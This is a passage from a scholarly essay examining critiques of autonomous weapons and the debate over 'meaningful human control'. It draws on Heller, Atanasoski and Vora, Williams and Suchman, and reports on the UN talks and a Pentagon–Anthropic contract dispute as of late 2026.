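The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller also accuses the critics of idealising people, but Atanasoski and Vora would be unlikely to welcome his conclusion. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller argues that nearly every objection to killer robots is based on their not being human. Some critics say that a person who kills must be able to suffer for it and must risk his own life, a demand close to Chamayou's complaint about drones. Others say that machines can never obey the laws of war because they lack understanding and compassion. Heller replies that both groups imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls destructive emotions. Psychologists have found that real people under stress are prone to bias, fear and anger. A fair comparison would be between machines and real soldiers,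 and Heller thinks the machines might do rather well.

Like Atanasoski and Vora in chapter 6, Heller therefore regards the human in the campaign's arguments as an ideal. He treats this ideal as a factual mistake that psychology can correct, while they treat it as a product of slavery and empire that better psychology would not remove. They would also have reason to distrust Heller's alternative, because a machine that keeps the soldier's reason without his panic is still modelled on the liberal subject. Duke University Press's summary of *Surrogate Humanity* mentions engineers who design robots as "more perfect versions of the human", including "more rational killers".

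Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who study the ethics of war, argue that critics can reject autonomous weapons without romanticising people or war. They defend such critics in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on Heller's article. People often behave badly, but it still matters that a machine does not understand human situations, the value of a life or the horror of a violent death. Lawmakers wrote the laws of war for beings with human abilities and limits, so the critics' case depends on a "compatibility between flawed humans and flawed law".

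This reply succeeds on the logical point, because someone can say that a machine can never feel pity without claiming that soldiers usually do. The argument from accountability depends even less on soldiers feeling pity, since a court can try a cruel soldier as easily as a kind one. Heller can still answer that an ability people rarely use protects few civilians. If a machine killed fewer civilians, its lack of pity would be a poor reason to prefer the soldier.

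Renic and Schwarz had already given a reason to doubt that comparison in 2023. According to Guneysu (2026), they observed that some of the worst violence in modern history, including colonial wars and genocide, was systematic, and they argued that killing with autonomous weapons is always systematic. Counting errors per strike would miss this danger, because an efficient system can make mass killing easy to begin and hard to interrupt. The argument brings opposition to autonomous weapons much closer to Atanasoski and Vora, since it starts from colonial violence and does not rely on the idea of a noble soldier. It is also uncomfortable for the campaign, because people carried out the colonial massacres and genocides, which shows that a human presence is not enough to prevent systematic killing.

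People can therefore oppose killer robots without idealising the human. Chapter 6 is stronger as a criticism of how campaigners have often spoken, including Asaro in 2025, than as a claim about what any opponent must believe.

### The turn to digital dehumanisation

The campaign has changed its language since *Losing Humanity*. In a 2021 statement, Stop Killer Robots, as the coalition now calls itself, said it was seeking new leaders and a wider range of perspectives. It wanted a treaty under which people would value one another "not through calculation but through understanding". It has also adopted the term "digital dehumanisation" for the process by which people become data that machines sort and act on. The term covers autonomous weapons, as the extreme case, and software that police or border guards might use. Its page on the subject features a talk by Matt Mahmoudi, who works on artificial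 intelligence and human rights at Amnesty International. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko 2025) reports that the campaign was still warning in 2024 about weapons that reduce their targets "to data points".

This came with an interest in intersectionality, the idea that forms of disadvantage such as racism and sexism combine, so that a Black woman may face problems that neither Black men nor white women do. Feminist opponents of the weapons were making similar arguments. Conway's (2020) report for the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy, *Smashing the Patriarchy*, included a chapter on racism and imperialism alongside chapters on masculinity and gender-based violence.

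These changes answer part of Atanasoski and Vora's criticism. *Losing Humanity* mostly discussed civilians in general. A campaigner who asks whom a targeting system will misidentify, and whose data it was trained on, has begun to ask who gets treated as human. The concept also applies beyond autonomous weapons. An analyst who selects a man to be killed because of his phone records has reduced him to data, even if a human pilot fires the missile.

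The campaign's picture of the human has changed less. Its page carries the slogan "Less autonomy. More humanity", which again presents humanity as the remedy for what machines do. The word "dehumanisation" also suggests that people had their humanity until a computer took it away. For Atanasoski and Vora, enslaved and colonised people were never securely recognised as human by those who ruled them, and clerks reduced people to entries in a ledger long before computers. The campaign could accept this history and still demand a ban, and its attention to racism suggests that many members already do.

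The campaign's remedy also does not necessarily address the harm it identifies. If that harm lies in treating people as data, it can occur even when a person approves every strike. Jacobin's review of King's book argues that fear of killer robots has distracted attention from corporate software that already shapes military judgment, while armies keep just enough procedural "human control" to deflect responsibility. The 2021 statement asks for a treaty that promotes human control over the use of force, but such a treaty would address digital dehumanisation only if the person in control could see more than the data.

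## What the critique means for rules on human control of weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. Most accept that people should keep some control over the use of force, but they disagree about how much. Atanasoski and Vora's criticism of the campaign raises the separate question of who would hold this control and over whom.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

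According to Williams (2021) in *Locating LAWS*, the British disarmament group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 paper on British government policy on killer robots. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) Article 36 meant the phrase to start a discussion and left much of its meaning open.

In her chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025), the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman describes two attempts to define "meaningful human control". In one, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2015 that operators must make informed and conscious decisions, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that an attack is lawful. Before that, people must design and test the weapon and train its operators.

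The roboticist Noel Sharkey ranked five arrangements for carrying out an attack, from the one that leaves the most to the operator to the one that leaves the least. In the first, the operator finds the target and starts the attack. In the second, software offers several targets and the operator chooses among them. In the third, the software chooses and a person must approve. In the fourth, the software chooses and a person has only a limited time to object. In the fifth, nobody is involved. Suchman reports that only the first arrangement, and possibly the second, meets the minimum that Sharkey considers necessary.

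Some weapons already in service might not meet such standards. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied air and missile defences, including warships' automatic guns. Williams reports that they found problems with people's ability to set a system's limits, define where it operates and supervise it well enough to notice a malfunction. A strict treaty could therefore affect equipment that navies have relied on for years, which helps explain why some governments prefer looser wording.

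### The formulas states prefer

The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which comes from a 2012 Defense Department directive revised in 2023. "Appropriate" lets the required amount of judgment vary with the weapon. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that less human involvement can sometimes be better, because a ship's defensive gun can hit a missile faster and more accurately than a human gunner.

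Israel went further that year, arguing that people always decide whether to use a weapon, however autonomous it is. On that view, human control already exists and needs no new rule. France, Germany and several other European states proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons to make sure they comply with the laws of war. China has defined the weapons in question as inherently indiscriminate and impossible to stop after activation. A ban based on that definition might leave most real weapons unaffected.

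Many governments from Latin America, Africa and Asia want a binding treaty, and some of them appeal to human dignity. Delegates to the talks have largely dropped the word "meaningful" from "meaningful human control" because they could not agree on what it required. The International Committee of the Red Cross still uses it, urging states in the headline of its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

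Loose wording makes agreement easier because each government can sign with its own interpretation in mind. It can also make automated warfare look more acceptable than it is. If Israel's interpretation prevailed, any weapon a person had switched on would count as under human control, and an army could cite the treaty in its defence. Focusing on the moment of attack has a similar effect because it draws attention away from the software that collects and sorts data about people long before anyone fires.

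### Which human is in control

Even a precisely worded rule would not address Atanasoski and Vora's concerns. Lawmakers can require a human decision without asking which humans decide, which humans are targeted or whose judgement counts as fully human. Schnepf quotes chapter 6 but reports no comment by Atanasoski and Vora on "meaningful human control", so applying their theory to the phrase is an inference.

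The surrogate human effect raises a doubt about how rules on human control treat the target. Such a rule casts the operator as the liberal subject and the person on the screen as only the object of the decision. An army could follow the rule in every attack and still use these weapons only in places whose inhabitants it considers less valuable than its own citizens.

Another doubt is whether the operator exercises any real judgment. An army with a fast targeting program has an incentive to keep an operator visible, because his presence makes automatic output look like human judgment. The errand service Alfred did the opposite, hiding its workers so that the service would look automatic. If the operator has no real opportunity to disagree, he supports the army's claim to be humane much as Alfred's workers supported the customer's feeling of independence. He may also be blamed when something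 goes wrong, although officers above him decide how fast he must work.

Williams, who teaches at Durham University, reached a similar conclusion about the target without citing *Surrogate Humanity*. He argues that defining meaningful control requires first deciding who is a "meaningful human". In his view, specialists have unknowingly assumed a person who closely resembles the rational, rights-holding Western man.

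Williams finds this assumption in three fields. Security scholars worry about arms races and accidental escalation between great powers, so they want a controller who can calculate calmly in a crisis. They take their lessons from the Cold War, although Western states have used force far more often to colonise other peoples and put down resistance. Lawyers start from an individual with rights, but Williams points out that international law once applied a "standard of civilisation", by which European powers decided which non-white peoples deserved legal standing. Engineers tend to treat law and ethics as problems that a computer could solve with enough data, and some compare autonomous weapons with safer cars.

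This leaves out the people most likely to live under the weapons. In the work he surveyed, Williams found no interest in asking people who had experienced drone strikes how they would regulate autonomous weapons, which tasks they would allow, or how much military advantage they would give up for more control. He wants researchers to ask them and to let these communities lead the work. He also wants to draw on traditions such as Daoism and Andean indigenous thought, in which a person's moral standing comes from relationships with others. Only one work in his survey deliberately used a non-Western idea. In it, Christof Heyns, the former UN expert on unlawful killings, referred to the African concept of ubuntu, but only to support an existing legal right to dignity.

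Williams does not call the debate neocolonial, and he does not want to abandon meaningful human control. His article contains no interviews with people who have lived under drones, and he says researchers cannot assume in advance what such people would think.

Williams's treatment of governments outside the West is less convincing. Venezuela, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, demanded compliance with the laws of war, as did Brazil, Sri Lanka and South Africa. Williams sees this as a sign of how narrow the debate is, because these governments argue in Western legal terms. But they may have chosen those terms because law is one of the few ways weaker states can restrain stronger ones. The State of Palestine told the talks in 2021 that armies would probably test and use the weapons first in the Global South, and it still wanted a legal rule.

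Atanasoski and Vora would probably agree with Williams about the archetype but doubt that consulting more people would be enough. An army could consult villagers about the rules for attacking their district and then attack it anyway. Williams treats the liberal individual as one culture's idea of a human being, which crowds out others, while Atanasoski and Vora think that individual depends on other people being unfree.

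### Control over the decision to go to war

Suchman moves the argument from the weapon to the institutions that use it. In a 2016 statement to the Geneva talks, which her chapter revisits, she argued that no machine could reliably tell fighters from civilians. A programmer would need a definition of a civilian that a computer could apply, but the law mainly defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Soldiers have to judge who is a civilian from the situation. Suchman therefore concluded that lethal autonomous weapons were unlawful.

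Suchman now considers that argument incomplete. A person can control every shot in a war that should never have begun. She asks what would happen if "meaningful human control" also covered the actions of military institutions, including the decision to start a war, and if it belonged to all the people in whose name a state fights.

Her example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegates before a vote on the war. She hoped that publication might stop the invasion, but it went ahead despite enormous demonstrations. The British government charged her under the Official Secrets Act and dropped the case in 2004, after her lawyer threatened to use the trial to examine whether the war was legal. None of these events concerned how well soldiers controlled their weapons.

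Suchman does not cite Atanasoski and Vora, but her account of autonomy is close to theirs. She argues that autonomy depends on how people and machines are arranged, and that neither a person nor a machine has it alone. An operator with good information and time to think can exercise judgement that would be impossible in a rush. She calls the demand for meaningful human control "vital" for limiting further automation, but she rejects the idea that reason and control can make war acceptable.

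Suchman's proposal answers only part of the concern about race and empire. It would give more influence over a war to citizens of the attacking country, but not to the people under attack. A well-informed public can vote for a war abroad because it places little value on foreign lives. International courts and institutions could correct for this if powerful states obeyed them. Suchman wants stronger ones, but her own example shows how little they could do in 2003.

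### The case for an imperfect rule

Someone can accept much of the critique and still support a treaty requiring human control of weapons. A court can investigate whether an officer approved a target, what the officer knew and how long the decision took, but it cannot easily decide whether the officer's idea of humanity comes from colonial history. Negotiators need a minimum standard that governments can write into military orders, even if it leaves larger injustices in place.

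Such a standard would also help identify who is responsible. Heyns argued that it is hard to see how anyone could be accountable without meaningful human control. Williams lists reasons why responsibility might still disappear: commanders may not understand the software, a system that learns may behave unpredictably, and events may move too fast for anyone to intervene. These problems are reasons to demand better control, and they would be worse if no person had to approve anything.

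Some proposals would also make someone answer to the victims. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof has suggested "war torts", which would apply ideas from civil law to damage caused by autonomous weapons. A victim's family might then obtain compensation without proving that an operator had committed a crime. The money would matter to the family, though Atanasoski and Vora might still object that it leaves the relation between the two sides unchanged.

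The practical disagreement is about whether an imperfect check reduces harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the attacks a program suggests is wrongful and that its operator catches half of these mistakes. If an army considers 100 suggestions, it makes about five wrongful attacks instead of ten. But if the operator's presence reassures the army enough to consider 300, it makes about 15. The number of attacks therefore matters as much as the quality of each approval.

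### An operator with 20 seconds

An analyst at a headquarters might use a computer program that suggests people to attack. The program might select a man because of his phone contacts and movements. The analyst would see a score, a map and a short video clip, and would have 20 seconds to approve or reject the attack before the next suggestion appeared. At that speed, the analyst could make decisions about 180 people an hour.

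Although this case is invented, the problem is well known. Williams notes that people tend to defer to a system that is usually right, even when other information contradicts it. An analyst who has approved 50 sensible suggestions has little reason to question the next one.

A government that follows the American formula might accept this arrangement if engineers had tested the program and the analyst had proper training. It could argue that the commander exercised judgement earlier, when deciding where and for how long to use the system. The engineer Mary Cummings would also put more effort into the earlier stages, because she doubts that people make good decisions under such pressure. She prefers "meaningful human certification", which involves testing a weapon thoroughly before an army uses it.

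Supporters of meaningful human control would change the analyst's job. They would give the analyst more time and limit the number of suggestions per shift. The analyst would see the evidence behind the score, could check it against an independent source, and could reject a suggestion without special justification. They would also keep a record of who approved what. Sharkey would probably go further and have the analyst choose the target, with the software in a supporting role.

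Atanasoski and Vora's theory raises questions that these changes do not answer, such as whose phones the army monitors and why a man in that district becomes a suspect by calling his cousin. More time might not help if the analyst already expects to see fighters, as the crew that followed the Afghan convoy in 2010 did.

Several concrete demands would fit the critique, although Atanasoski and Vora do not make them in their published articles. An army could stop treating age and sex as evidence that someone is a fighter. It could publish the number of people it kills in each place, and investigators could take evidence from survivors as well as from the operator's screen. Williams would also ask residents what kind of accountability they would recognise as justice. Suchman would want analysts to be able to refuse to take part in an illegal war, and voters to be able to stop it.

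Most of these changes are compatible. A treaty could give the analyst more time and also require an army to count the dead. The conflict arises when a government treats the 20-second approval as proof that the whole operation is humane. The critics fear that governments will use the minimum standard as an excuse in this way.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a program that waits for an analyst's approval, because such a program falls outside the usual definitions, including the Pentagon definition that Bächle and Bareis quote. King found in his interviews that armies mostly use artificial intelligence in this supporting role, so much of the automation that concerns Atanasoski and Vora could continue under a complete ban on killer robots.

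### The rules in December 2026

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, but governments have agreed to start drafting an international instrument. They are working within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. UN talks produced a text on autonomous weapons in early September, as Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November and ended in the early hours of 21 November after a night of negotiations.

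The conference's chair, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that drafting would take two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the result would be legally binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the agreement's weak wording to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Nearly 100 states wanted to negotiate a binding ban. A campaign count published halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons at mid-point*, gives almost the same number.

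Switzerland's foreign ministry called the agreement "a significant step forward", in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing. Both descriptions are reasonable, because after more than a decade of talks states have a mandate to write something, but decisions under this convention require consensus, so the countries that resisted a binding ban can block one in 2028.

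Three days later the Red Cross took the matter to the UN Security Council. According to the title of its president's speech, no weapon should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

The General Assembly is another route, because a majority there can act without the consent of the great powers. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. Another resolution, in 2024, led to the New York meeting of May 2025 at which Asaro spoke. These resolutions put political pressure on governments but do not bind them. The Assembly could start separate treaty negotiations, but a treaty would not directly restrain the weapons of main producers that did not join.

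American policy permits autonomous weapons. The 2023 directive requires senior officials to review certain systems before the armed forces develop and use them, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. At the November conference, the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

Human control of weapons has also been at issue in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in October. According to the law firm Herbert Smith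 Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

A contract can set limits faster than a treaty, but only the buyer and the seller negotiate it. The assurance on surveillance would have protected only Americans. Foreigners whom an army might watch or attack had no part in the negotiations, and they would still have had none if the company had won.
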